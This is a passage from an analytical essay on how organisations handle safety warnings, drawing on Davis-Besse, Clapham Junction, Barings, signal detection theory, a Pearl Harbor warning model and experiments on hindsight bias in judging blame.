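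In July 1979, John Ahearne, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, asked its staff whether anything would have changed if the memo had gone further. Denton (1980), who directed reactor regulation, called any answer "highly subjective" in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, but thought that a year would have been long enough to alert the plants, change their procedures and avoid much of the harm. He was somewhat uncertain because the staff had not paid much attention to procedures before the accident. The memo would also have had no effect on some other errors, such as the failure to close a valve.

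The sender would also have mattered, because the regulator would have given high priority to a warning that Babcock and Wilcox or a utility had endorsed, and much lower priority to the same information without an endorsement. In an earlier draft of the reply, the staff believed that an unendorsed warning would have moved too slowly to help. In the final version, however, Denton thought that clear information from any source a year ahead would probably have been enough.

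The regulator's own record makes the earlier draft more believable. In November 1977 it received a long memo from Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility considering a similar reactor. Michelson predicted the same mistake by operators. Perrow recounts that the regulator acknowledged the problem, told nobody else, and seems to have lost the memo in its files. Babcock and Wilcox got the memo in April 1978 and took nine months to reply that it had already considered these matters. Michelson's memo was harder to act on than Dunn's because it raised several concerns at once. Still, a warning that got out of Karrasch's office could easily have been lost again in Washington a few months later.

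### Many weak signals at Mid Staffordshire

Dunn's case is unusually clear because one memo describes the danger, the evidence and the remedy. Inquiries more often list dozens of small signs. The patient-safety researcher Carl Macrae discusses such lists in connection with Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust where investigators found appalling failures of care. In *Early warnings, weak signals and learning from healthcare disasters* (2014), he writes that inquiries after such disasters often find a "litany" of early warnings that professionals and organisations "missed, misunderstood or discounted".

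A long list of complaints and poor figures is weaker evidence of a failure to pass warnings on than a memo is. Anyone who searches a large hospital's files for long enough will find both, even if the hospital treats its patients well. Dekker's objection to collecting scattered remarks into a story applies fully here.

One partial answer is that Macrae is writing about organisations whose job was to monitor the safety and quality of care. A ward manager who saw one bad sign can fairly say that the others were somewhere else, but that defence is weaker for a body that exists to collect the signs, even if each one was faint. How faint they were may also depend on the organisation. Choo quotes the researchers Snook and Connor, who argue that a signal is weak because people in the organisation perceive it that way, often because it falls outside everyone's speciality.

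Macrae recommends that hospitals and regulators look for small signs that they do not understand something, keep an up-to-date list of the specific failures they fear, and publish what they learn about risks across the whole health service. After a disaster, investigators could also compare a warning with the failures listed beforehand, instead of relying only on their own sense of what was obvious.

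### Hidden on the Clapham Junction crash

On 12 December 1988 a crowded commuter train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction in London and then struck a third, killing 35 people and injuring nearly 500. Hidden, the barrister who led the inquiry, warned himself about hindsight in the opening pages of *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (1989). He compared it to a powerful beam with a lens that can distort, and wrote that an investigator must avoid it to be fair. He still concluded that managers at all levels of the regional signalling department had "failed abysmally".

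During work on new signalling, someone had left an old wire connected at one end and loose at the other. The loose end touched its former contact and fed current to a signal, which then failed to turn red when a train was standing beyond it. Railway engineers call a fault that makes the signalling less safe a wrong-side failure.

The department had received its warning three years earlier, in November 1985, when wrong-side failures occurred at Oxted, Northfleet and East Croydon, where two passenger trains collided side-on without injuring any passengers. One of the Oxted failures was the most similar to the later one at Clapham, because staff could have found the fault through an independent wire count and proper testing. An engineer named Davies reported on the Oxted incidents to a monthly meeting of senior managers. The regional engineer, Hale, expressed great concern, and according to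 the minutes, the region's procedures seemed "faulty or non-existent at key points". So the people who could fix the problem had read the warning and agreed with it. Hidden then traced what became of their decisions.

| What managers decided | What happened |
|---|---|
| To give a provisional testing instruction full authority (November 1985) | Most staff went on treating it as a draft |
| To produce a full testing procedure, "more urgent than ever" | It took 18 months, and even then staff did not consider it in force |
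| To set up a team to raise standards and train testers (August 1986) | The team spent its time testing, trained almost nobody, and broke up in May 1988 |
| To review serious failures every month | Failures caused by poor testing stayed at five a year in 1985, 1986 and 1987 |

Hale told the inquiry that failures arising from new work had steadily declined. He had followed the totals from a computer system that put all wrong-side failures in one category, so a dead bulb on a signalman's panel counted the same as a fault that could send a train into an occupied stretch of track.

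A critic can fairly point out that there was a lot of noise in the data. The resignalling scheme had 114 wrong-side failures between 1985 and 1988, and only two came from poor checking or testing. British Rail had to go back to original documents to produce some of the figures for the inquiry, so in Dekker's terms the data were available but hardly observable. Five failures a year are also too few to reveal much of a trend.

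But Hidden faulted the managers for not checking whether their remedies were working, rather than for failing to predict a crash from these numbers. They had identified the problem and chosen the remedies themselves in 1985. A manager could have asked in 1987 how many testers the new team had trained, without knowing what would happen at Clapham. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide from a European safety association, divides learning from an incident into reporting it, analysing it, planning changes, making them and monitoring the results. The department did the first three reasonably well.

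This makes Clapham hard to place among the usual kinds of ignored warning. People in the department accepted the warning rather than losing or rejecting it, but then let the response lapse.

Most such warnings never got above the department. Senior levels of British Rail considered a wrong-side failure only if it had caused an accident that the law required them to report. The failure at East Croydon met that test, but those at Oxted and Northfleet did not, because staff had found them in time. Senior levels therefore did not consider the most useful warnings, which were faults found before anyone had been in a collision. The executives were meanwhile worried about drivers passing red signals, which had risen to 800 incidents a year. They were right to take this danger seriously, but it worked rather like one of Turner's decoys, which draw attention away from other dangers. Hidden found that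 nobody in management seemed to recognise that an unprotected wrong-side failure, one that no other part of the system would catch, carried the same risk.

Barings, a British merchant bank, also failed to act on a warning, this time near the top. Choo recounts that in mid-1994 its internal auditors objected that Nick Leeson was running both the trading and the back office, which settles and records trades, at its Singapore futures business, and recommended separating the two roles. The chief executive of the investment banking group and its finance director both saw the report, and people at the bank considered it important. By February 1995 nobody had acted on the recommendation, and Leeson's unauthorised trades had lost $1 billion and bankrupted the bank. Banks keep traders away from their own records because nobody can tell in advance which trader will hide a loss, so the auditors did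 not need to foresee Leeson's losses, and had not, to object to his holding both roles.

People can forget even an inquiry's own warnings. Rail accident investigators looking into a later collision at London Waterloo found that someone had added wiring without the safeguards that the testing standards required. RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) includes their concern that the railway industry may be forgetting some of the lessons of Clapham.

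Another document in Hidden's report, a letter, reached the top and deserved a good answer, but it was about a different danger from the loose wire. In January 1988 Maurice Holmes, British Rail's director of operations, wrote to the joint managing director that high safety standards were starting to erode. He added that he would not like "a major disaster with loss of life" to be what forced the railway to invest in modern safety aids. The letter looks like the most damning document in the report because 35 people died at Clapham eleven months later. But Holmes mainly had in mind automatic train protection, which guards against drivers' mistakes, and the driver at Clapham had passed every signal correctly. Holmes also believed at the time that the railway was still within the margins of safety.

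## The view that the sorting process, and not the single memo, should be judged

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, repeats a story about a retired researcher from the British Foreign Office. The man reputedly said that worriers had come to him every year from 1903 to 1950 with predictions of war. "I denied it each time," he said. "I was only wrong twice." If he gave one answer a year, he was right about 45 times out of 47, and he could have done this without reading any reports.

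An inquiry into either world war could have found a warning he had dismissed. That alone would not show that he was bad at his job, because anyone who forecasts wars will miss some. His fault was that he gave the same answer whether or not war was coming, which is also why his 45 correct answers do not show that he was good at it. People who take the third view of ignored warnings want to judge organisations the same way, by how they filter serious and harmless warnings in general, with the memo in the inquiry's files counted as one result among many.

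### Two overlapping groups of warnings

Signal detection theory describes this kind of sorting mathematically. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to pick faint signals out of noise, and psychologists now apply it to human judgement. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) uses scowling as an example. A scowl may mean someone is angry or just concentrating. Angry people scowl harder on average, but the two groups overlap, so a moderate scowl could come from either. An observer who has to react picks a threshold and treats every scowl above it as anger.

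Suppose someone at a company scores each incoming warning by how alarming it looks. On a chart of the scores, the harmless warnings form a large hump towards the low end, and the serious ones form a much smaller hump further up. The humps overlap because some harmless warnings sound terrifying and some serious ones sound dull. Every warning that scores above the threshold goes up a level, so lowering the threshold sends up more warnings of both kinds.

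The company can reduce both errors at once only by making the two groups overlap less. It can do this by finding out something that differs between them, for instance by calling the engineer or repeating a test. Lynn and colleagues therefore measure sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell the groups apart, separately from bias, which is where the observer has set the threshold.

Blaming an organisation for an error often changes only how readily it issues warnings. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how critics blamed US agencies for failing to connect the dots before the attacks of September 2001, and then for connecting too many when Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction. An agency that lowers its threshold for warnings after a miss will soon become known for false alarms. It then raises the threshold again,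 which makes another miss more likely. Throughout this cycle, its analysts may get no better at telling real threats from false ones.

### A thousand warnings a year

Sorting is hard when serious warnings are rare. Suppose a company receives 1,000 warnings a year, of which 2 are serious, and its filter passes 90 per cent of the serious warnings and 5 per cent of the others. In an average year, it sends up 1.8 serious warnings and 49.9 harmless ones, so only about 3.5 per cent of the warnings that reach executives are serious. An executive who opens one of these memos expecting it to be harmless will be right more than 96 per cent of the time, even though the filter is quite good.

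The company could move the threshold. If we assume that both humps are bell curves of the same width, the same filter could produce any of these results:

| Serious warnings passed | Harmless warnings passed | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 2 |
| 80% | 1.9% | 19 |
| 90% | 5% | 50 |
| 99% | 27% | 274 |
| 99.9% | 57% | 564 |

Cutting misses from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would produce more than five times as many false alarms. The last step is worse, because the filter would then pass more than half of everything.

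Alternatively, the company could have a second person read the 52 warnings and escalate only those that this reader also passes. If the second reader is as good as the first and makes mistakes independently, about 4 warnings a year reach the executives, and 39 per cent of them are serious. This is much better for the executives, but a serious warning now has to pass two readers, so the chance of losing it rises from 10 per cent to 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

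The second reader could instead check the warnings that the first one closed and reopen any that look serious. The chance of losing a serious warning then falls to 1 per cent, with about 97 false alarms a year. A single reader would have to raise 274 false alarms to do as well. The second reading does more than move the threshold, because two independent readings contain more information than one. But this version also takes more work, because the second reader has to read another 948 memos.

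All of this depends on the readers being independent. If both see the same one-line summary, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and if they always agree, the second reading changes nothing.

The readers also affect each other through their workload. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed aircraft cockpits and control rooms where an automatic alarm alerts a busy human, who then checks for a problem. Designers usually chose the setting that gave the alarm the best results by itself. Sorkin and Woods calculated that this setting would not give the best results for the alarm and the human together, and that designers could improve those results a lot by allowing for how busy the human was. By the same reasoning, a safety department can't choose its threshold sensibly without knowing how much the people above it have time to read.

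### The price of a false alarm

Where should the threshold be? Let *p* be the probability that a warning is serious, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. If the filter escalates the warning, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_F. If it closes the warning, the expected cost is *p* × C_M. Escalating is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C_F < *p* × C_M,

which rearranges to

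*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the filter should escalate any warning that is more likely than not to be serious. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. Before anyone has read them, each of the company's 1,000 warnings has a 0.2 per cent chance of being serious, so the rule would escalate them all.

A first reading changes this, since the warnings it closes have only about a 0.02 per cent chance of being serious, well below the threshold. But the second reading, which had looked so helpful, is not justified under the rule, because the warnings it closes still have nearly a 0.4 per cent chance of being serious. All 52 warnings that pass the first reading would therefore go up. Counting each miss as 1,000 false alarms, the company can expect the equivalent of 998 false alarms a year if it escalates everything,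 about 250 with one reading and about 380 with two.

The rule is flawed because it gives the same weight to the first false alarm of the year as to the nine-hundredth, although by then the executives may have stopped reading. Suppose they have time to read 50 memos properly. If all 1,000 arrive in no particular order, each serious warning has a 5 per cent chance of a proper reading. With one reading by the filter, the chance rises to about 87 per cent. If the executives can read only 10 memos properly, the chance is 17 per cent with one reading by the filter and 81 per cent with two.

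Betts wrote that even as a low-level staff member of the US National Security Council, he never had time to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work. A false alarm can also damage the credibility of later warnings. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, expected an attack in May 1973, but none came. According to *Analysis, War, and Decision*, he then found it hard to argue with the intelligence officers and could not persuade colleagues in October, when the attack did come.

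Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, add this effect to the equation. They start with the standard rule from weather forecasting, that a warning should be given when the probability exceeds the cost of protecting yourself divided by the loss you would otherwise suffer. (This is the same rule as above if C_M counts only the extra cost of being caught unprepared.) For Aesop's shepherd boy, they price an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and three lost sheep at $600, so he should cry wolf once the probability of a wolf exceeds 10 per cent. He would then be wrong up to 90 per cent of the time, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

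They then assume that people respond less often when the threshold is low. In the simplest version, a forecaster who warns at 30 per cent gets a response 30 per cent of the time, and one who warns only when certain always gets a response. If forecasts of every probability are equally common, the best threshold is about 58 per cent, even when protecting yourself costs almost nothing. For people who tolerate false alarms fairly well, and for whom protection costs a hundredth of the loss, the best threshold is nearer 30 per cent, which is still thirty times what the standard rule gives.

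A company should not copy these percentages into its procedures, because Roulston and Smith chose the response curves for convenience and say the real relationship is poorly understood. They also found that when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5 per cent. A board that worries about rare disasters may be in that position, and would then gain more from a filter that better distinguishes real warnings from false alarms.

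### What one miss proves

In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 80 have a good filter that loses 10 per cent of serious warnings and 20 have a poor one that loses 50 per cent. If each company receives one serious warning, the good filters lose 8 and the poor filters lose 10. Knowing only that a company lost its warning therefore raises the chance that its filter is poor from 20 per cent to 56 per cent (10 in 18).

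So one miss is evidence of a poor filter, but it leaves a 44 per cent chance that the filter is good. The company's other serious warnings can change that figure a lot. If investigators find that the filter also lost a second one, the chance that it is poor rises to 86 per cent. If they instead find three that it escalated correctly, the chance falls to 18 per cent, slightly below the starting estimate.

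The 56 per cent is also too high for most inquiries, because someone went looking for a miss. At two serious warnings a year, a company receives ten in five years, and even a good filter has a 65 per cent chance of losing at least one of them. If we know only that at least one was missed, the chance that the filter is poor is about 28 per cent, not much higher than before anyone opened the files.

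On the other hand, some warnings, such as Dunn's memo at Babcock and Wilcox, are much harder to lose than others. Suppose a good filter would lose only 1 per cent of warnings as clear as that, and a poor one 30 per cent. If we start with a 20 per cent chance that the filter is poor, a single miss raises it to 88 per cent. The memo therefore still matters when we judge the process, because its wording on the day it arrived determines how strongly the miss counts against the filter. Hindsight bias can return here, since the investigators who decide how clear the memo was already know what happened.

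### A calculation for Pearl Harbor

In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell work through a full decision to warn. Their imaginary analyst is in the US Navy's War Plans Division and starts on 27 November 1941, the day after American listeners last picked up a signal they attributed to the Japanese carriers. Every twelve hours the analyst notes that the radios are still silent, revises the odds on where the carriers are and where they are going, and projects their movements. The analyst then compares the expected loss from issuing an alert now with the expected loss from waiting.

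The starting odds, taken from documents of the time, are 86 per cent that the carriers' next target is Manila Bay and just under 10 per cent that it is Oahu, where Pearl Harbor lies. Blum and Paté-Cornell judged radio silence likely in Japanese home waters or the open Pacific, and unlikely near China or the Pacific islands Japan already held. Each silent half-day therefore makes a voyage to Hawaii slightly more probable. Naval intelligence in 1941 took the same silence to mean that the carriers were in port.

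Even so, the analyst never expects an attack on Pearl Harbor. On 6 December, the day before the attack, the estimated chance of one on Oahu in the following week is still only 2.5 per cent. Yet the calculation favours an alert on 2 December, when the chance of an attack within the two days needed to prepare is too small to show up on a chart.

This is because Blum and Paté-Cornell treated an alert for Oahu as one hundred-thousandth as bad as an unexpected attack there. Under the simple rule above, that gives a threshold of about 1 in 100,000. Their calculation delays the alert only because war seemed less harmful the later it came, and because two days' notice was enough. An analyst could therefore have been right to warn of an attack on Pearl Harbor while thinking Manila was a much more likely target.

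It is unclear how well this result applies to 1941, because Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how bad American leaders thought an alert or a missed attack would be. They admit that only their own "sense of history" justifies the figures they used, and the date of the alert is sensitive to how bad an attack is assumed to be. An analyst also can't use the method to find out that the starting odds are wrong, or to warn of a crisis that nobody has imagined.

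The Army's July 1941 list of likely Japanese objectives did not mention Hawaii. Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu as a possible target, and knowing the outcome may have helped them think of it. They added it partly because other reports warned that Japan might act "unpredictably", which they took as a hint at an attack on the Pacific Fleet. A better reason was that two American commanders had written in March 1941 that a raiding force might reach Hawaii "with no prior warning from our intelligence service".

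A more serious limitation is that the model assumes an attack will come sooner or later, so an alert can be too early but never false. The model also treats each alert as equally burdensome however many came before it, which again treats the demand on attention as fixed. Earlier alerts had already come to nothing. A navy that applied a threshold of 1 in 100,000 to every threat would probably have spent much of 1941 on alert, and its crews might have paid little attention by December. Blum and Paté-Cornell note that real agencies need several layers of review because analysts would otherwise overwhelm their leaders.

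### Why Betts thought failures inevitable

Betts doubted that any such method, or any reorganisation, could end intelligence failures. He thought many sources of error were "unresolvable paradoxes and dilemmas rather than curable pathologies". For example, a US Senate committee complained that leaders preferred the latest raw reports to finished analysis, a habit that had contributed to the failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. But before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, people disregarded raw signs of an attack because analysts had concluded in their finished analysis that war was unlikely. Advice to favour finished analysis would have helped in the Cyprus crisis but done harm before the 1973 war.

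The usual remedies have similar drawbacks. A leader can ask advisers to argue for competing views, but this strengthens mistaken arguments as well as sound ones, and a leader who isn't an expert will struggle to choose between experts who disagree. Other proposals, such as always planning for the worst case, either take time that leaders don't have or create new problems.

Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws from Betts's work the propositions that accurate signals will always be somewhere in the system before a major failure and that failures will happen anyway. If both are true, investigators will find a neglected warning after every intelligence disaster, even at an agency that sorts warnings as well as anyone could. They could then learn very little about the agency from finding one, unless the warning was unusually clear.

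However, inevitable failures can still be more common in some places than in others. A filter that loses 10 per cent of serious warnings is much better than one that loses half. Betts did not oppose all reform. Dujmovic (2007), in a review of Betts's later book *Enemies of Intelligence*, reports a proposal to give a generalist known for exceptional thinking a formal role in every major estimate, in which the generalist would argue that things are about to change. Betts expected such changes to help only slightly.

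Betts argues that the major failures came mainly from leaders, who often heard correct estimates and dismissed them. A company could improve its safety department for years and still have executives who ignore the right memo. Judging the process properly therefore has to include the people at the top, not only the filter that decides what reaches them.

### Unknown odds and missing culprits

For a kind of harm that has never happened, nobody knows how many warnings are serious or how bad a miss would be, though the worked example assumed that somebody did. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 1 per cent, and if it is a million times as bad, the threshold is about one in a million. The company's unread warnings each have a 0.2 per cent chance of being serious, which is between the two thresholds, so under the same rule the company should either close all of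 them or escalate all of them, depending on someone's guess about how bad a miss would be. If directors declare that they will not tolerate any miss, as politicians tend to do about terrorist bombs, they commit the company to endless false alarms.

Even the two humps may be too simple. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the standard theory assumes every case is either signal or noise, but many warnings are partly right. An engineer may correctly report that a valve sticks but be wrong about what will happen when it does, and it is not obvious which hump that memo belongs in.

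Intelligence officials have declined to give probabilities on the grounds that each event is unique. Tetlock and Mellers agree that a single forecast can't be proved wrong unless it was 0 or 100 per cent. But an analyst who makes hundreds of forecasts leaves a record that can be checked. If the events given an 80 per cent chance happen only half the time, the analyst is overconfident, even though each event was unique. A company could score the people who sort its warnings in much the same way. This works best for small, frequent problems, and it is not known whether someone who judges those well will also recognise an unprecedented danger.

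The other objection is that nobody is responsible. A manager who closed a warning about a danger that later killed people can say that every filter loses some warnings, and that this was one of the expected 10 per cent. Betts accepted that people can be "wrong for the right reasons", in Dujmovic's words, but Dujmovic adds that this does not excuse intelligence professionals. Betts expected them to present unwelcome news so forcefully that leaders could not ignore it.

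The manager's excuse also needs evidence. Somebody must have chosen the threshold, known roughly how many serious warnings it would lose, and checked that estimate. If nobody did, the 10 per cent is a number invented after the accident, and the people who left the filter unexamined bear some responsibility. An expected error rate covers only honest mistakes, such as misjudging an ambiguous memo, so it doesn't excuse a manager who closed a clear memo to protect a bonus.

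Judging people by their process can also turn into judging their paperwork. Tetlock and Mellers warn that organisations under constant blame tend to build departments that display the right values and accomplish little else. In 2011 US intelligence agencies were rating analysts on how well they followed official standards of good reasoning, but had not established that higher-rated analysts made more accurate forecasts. The agencies also taught every trainee techniques for avoiding bias, and Tetlock and Mellers found no evidence that these worked. Even if every form had been filled in correctly, an inquiry would still need to establish how many serious warnings the filter had caught.

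## How far knowing the outcome distorts judgement, in experiments and in court

An investigator who reads a memo like Dunn's after an accident has to judge how clear it was on the day it arrived, while already knowing what happened next. Investigators who call a warning clear are probably right if that knowledge distorts their judgement only modestly, but if the distortion is severe, almost any memo could look damning and the hindsight argument is very strong. Psychologists have tried to measure the distortion by giving two groups the same facts and telling only one group the outcome.

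### Four endings to one war

In 1814 Hastings, the British governor-general of India, went to war with the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had been raiding across the frontier. There were only about 12,000 Gurkhas, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, and the officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats.

Fischhoff gave a 150-word passage with these facts to students at two Israeli universities, divided at random into five groups. One group read nothing else. The other four read an extra sentence about how the war ended, but each got a different ending, so most of them were reading about something that never happened. Everyone then estimated, in the light of the passage, how likely each of the four endings had been. These are the averages for students who read it in English:

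| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students who read that the Gurkhas had won, when in fact the British had, gave a Gurkha victory nearly twice the probability that students who were told no outcome did.

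Fischhoff also used passages about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an ending a higher probability after reading that it had happened. The rises averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. But only 2.1 per cent of those who knew an ending gave it a 100 per cent chance.

Fischhoff calculated that telling people how an event ended roughly doubled the odds they gave that ending. If the same held for a memo that put the chance of a part failing at 2 per cent, a reader who knew that the part had failed would judge the risk to have been about 4 per cent. This extrapolation is doubtful, because none of Fischhoff's endings started below 6.3 per cent, and the least likely ones gained the most. Still, judging the risk at 4 per cent is far from believing that everyone should have seen the failure coming.

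The students also rated how much each fact had mattered to the outcome, on a scale from one to seven. Among those who read the passage in Hebrew, the remark about officers learning caution scored 4.28 with no ending, 5.78 when the British had won and 4.11 when the Gurkhas had. Knowing an ending changed which facts stood out, but did not make the facts seem more important overall. In an inquiry this may do more harm than the shift in probabilities, because investigators choose a few dozen documents out of thousands, and the people who read their report see only those.

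Fischhoff then asked another 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. They still gave it 9.2 points more on average than people who didn't know it. A further 94 students guessed how others who knew no ending had answered, which is close to what an investigator does when asking what a manager could have seen. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who hadn't. One explanation Fischhoff offered is that people reason from the ending back to the beginning, as if solving a maze backwards, and so don't notice where someone coming in at the entrance could have got lost.

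### Repeating the experiment

Fischhoff's groups were small, mostly about 20 people each. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, using 890 people, and found the bias again. Their average effect was d = 0.60, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications. Fischhoff's original effect was about as large. The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 means that the average person who knows an ending gives it a higher probability than about 73 per cent of people who don't.

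FORRT also lists two failed replications. Seda and colleagues (2025) registered their plan before repeating the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil, and found no difference between the groups. When they pooled all their comparisons in an extra analysis, they got a small effect of d = 0.12. They give a range of 0.07 to 0.37 for this effect, but the midpoint of that range is 0.22, so one of these numbers may be a misprint. The other failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, may not be a separate result. Pinto also looked at depressive symptoms alongside the bias, and the sentence FORRT quotes from Pinto's results is almost identical to one from Seda and colleagues.

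The Brazilian sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect, but it was large enough to detect the one that Chen and colleagues found. If both teams divided people evenly among five groups, as in Fischhoff's first design, each comparison would involve about 86 people per group in Brazil and 178 in the larger study. With 86 per group, researchers would detect an effect of 0.60 about 98 per cent of the time, so bad luck is unlikely to explain a failure to detect an effect of that size. They would detect an effect of 0.39 about 73 per cent of the time, and one of 0.12 only about one time in eight.

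Language probably doesn't explain much either, because Fischhoff had got similar results in Hebrew and English. The Brazilian participants did need an adapted text, whereas Chen and colleagues describe their own replications as "very close". That leaves differences between the participants, such as how carefully they read about a war fought two centuries ago.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) calculated an average effect of d = 0.39 from 95 studies. An earlier review of 122 studies, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's *The hindsight bias* (1991), reported a correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. The two estimates are close, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 when two groups are the same size.

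Both reviews also found that the size of the bias depends on the kind of question. It is larger for "almanac" questions, such as the length of a river. Guilbault and colleagues found it smaller for real events and case histories, and smaller for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. An accident is a real event with a bad outcome, so the average of 0.39 may be too high for an inquiry for both reasons.

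Some researchers now think psychologists have overrated how general the bias is. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, quotes a 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and others, who asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed in hindsight. Their answers had almost no correlation (−0.01) with whether they had registered their plans beforehand. But this is weak evidence about inquiries, because a scientist usually remembers what the study was meant to find, while an investigator has to work out what somebody else was thinking.

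### A memo about a drawbridge

None of Fischhoff's students had to decide whether anyone was to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) came much closer to the problem of an ignored warning, and even included a memo. For half an hour, 76 Stanford students listened to actors and watched slides about a new drawbridge at Duluth. The city kept an operator there during the shipping season and had to decide whether to pay for one in winter too, in case ice or a loose boat got stuck under the bridge and made the river flood.

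The city's disaster commission had described this danger in a memo and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. A civil engineer from the commission presented the memo, and the commission's chairman attacked him or her as "overzealous". The river had risen to dangerous levels 14 times in 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge. In ten years, one dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in winter. A retired inspector said it had happened four or five times in forty years, but could not recall the occasions.

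An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood about $1 million, so the students only had to judge whether the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent. This is the test for negligence that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Deciding when to escalate a warning involves much the same calculation.

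Some students acted as a planning committee before the winter, and 6 out of 25 (24 per cent) wanted to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors. They heard that the city had not hired anyone, that a barge had jammed under the bridge in the first winter, and that the flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to use only what the city could have known when it decided, but 29 out of 51 (57 per cent) held the city liable. With so few students, the true gap between the groups could be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points.

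Another possible cause of the gap is that a trial invites people to blame someone in a way that a committee meeting doesn't. Kamin and Rachlinski also left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff has to prove the case. The jurors who held the city liable put the chance of a flood at about 18 per cent on average, hardly more than the 16 per cent from committee members who wanted an operator. Some students may have decided first and then picked a number above or below 10 per cent to match. In that case, it is hard to tell whether the flood raised their estimate of the risk or only made them more willing to blame the city.

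The committee members could also have been the ones who were wrong. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, points out that researchers had not tested which estimate was nearer the truth. People may underrate dangers they have never seen.

A flood in the first winter is also evidence of how dangerous the river is. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 20 per cent, for an average estimate of 11 per cent. After one flood, that estimate should rise to about 18 per cent. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, objects that courts treat such evidence in a "scattershot fashion", sometimes acknowledging its relevance and sometimes not. The flood does not, however, show what the city should have known beforehand.

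### Doctors, judges and accident investigators

Experience doesn't seem to protect people much. Peters describes a study of physicians and medical students who read about difficult cases. Thirty per cent of those who had not heard the final diagnosis ranked it as the most likely one, compared with 50 per cent of those who had heard it and were trying to ignore it. In another study Peters describes, anaesthetists judged the care in 21 cases that had gone badly. Their ratings of appropriate care fell by 31 per cent when they heard that the injury was permanent rather than temporary. If investigators react the same way, they will judge a manager who closed a memo more harshly after two deaths than after two broken arms.

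Company directors face a similar risk when a firm goes bankrupt. *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies with 1,729 participants. Legal professionals who knew that a company had failed judged the bankruptcy more foreseeable, and the director's actions worse, than those who did not know. The effect was stronger among those who believed in free will, which fits the researchers' suspicion that the bias comes partly from a wish to blame somebody.

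Judges have sometimes been less swayed by knowing the outcome. Strohmaier and colleagues mention an experiment in which judges deciding whether the police had good grounds for a search managed to ignore what the police had found. In another, judges showed less hindsight bias than mock jurors. But Guilbault and colleagues found no general difference between experts and other people, and earlier studies of legal professionals were mostly small.

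Accident investigators have a related problem. MacLean and Dror (2023), in *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, gave professional investigators and undergraduates a summary of an accident, written so that a worker and a tyre seemed equally responsible. Both groups attributed the accident more to the worker. When combined with two earlier studies that used the same summary, the results showed a tendency about three times as strong among the professionals (d = 0.97) as among the undergraduates (d = 0.32). The professionals were confident that they were being objective. This differs from hindsight bias, since everyone knew about the accident, but it would probably make hindsight bias worse, because an investigator who starts with the worker will look for things the worker should have noticed.

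### Trying to undo the bias

Kamin and Rachlinski also tested a remedy. In one version of the trial, the judge reminded the jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the flood might not have happened. The defence lawyer asked them to picture an operator sitting in a booth every hour of the winter, watching for floods. The remedy made no difference, as 14 out of 25 jurors held the city liable with it and 15 out of 26 without it.

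Kamin and Rachlinski suspected that the jurors had not really done the exercise. Researchers who had reduced the bias this way had made people write down reasons why something else could have happened, and even then some of the bias remained. Others had told people about the bias, urged them to try harder and rewarded them for unbiased answers, without success. Thinking about other outcomes can also backfire. Strohmaier and colleagues cite research in which people who found it hard to imagine a different ending took this as a sign that the real one had been likely all along.

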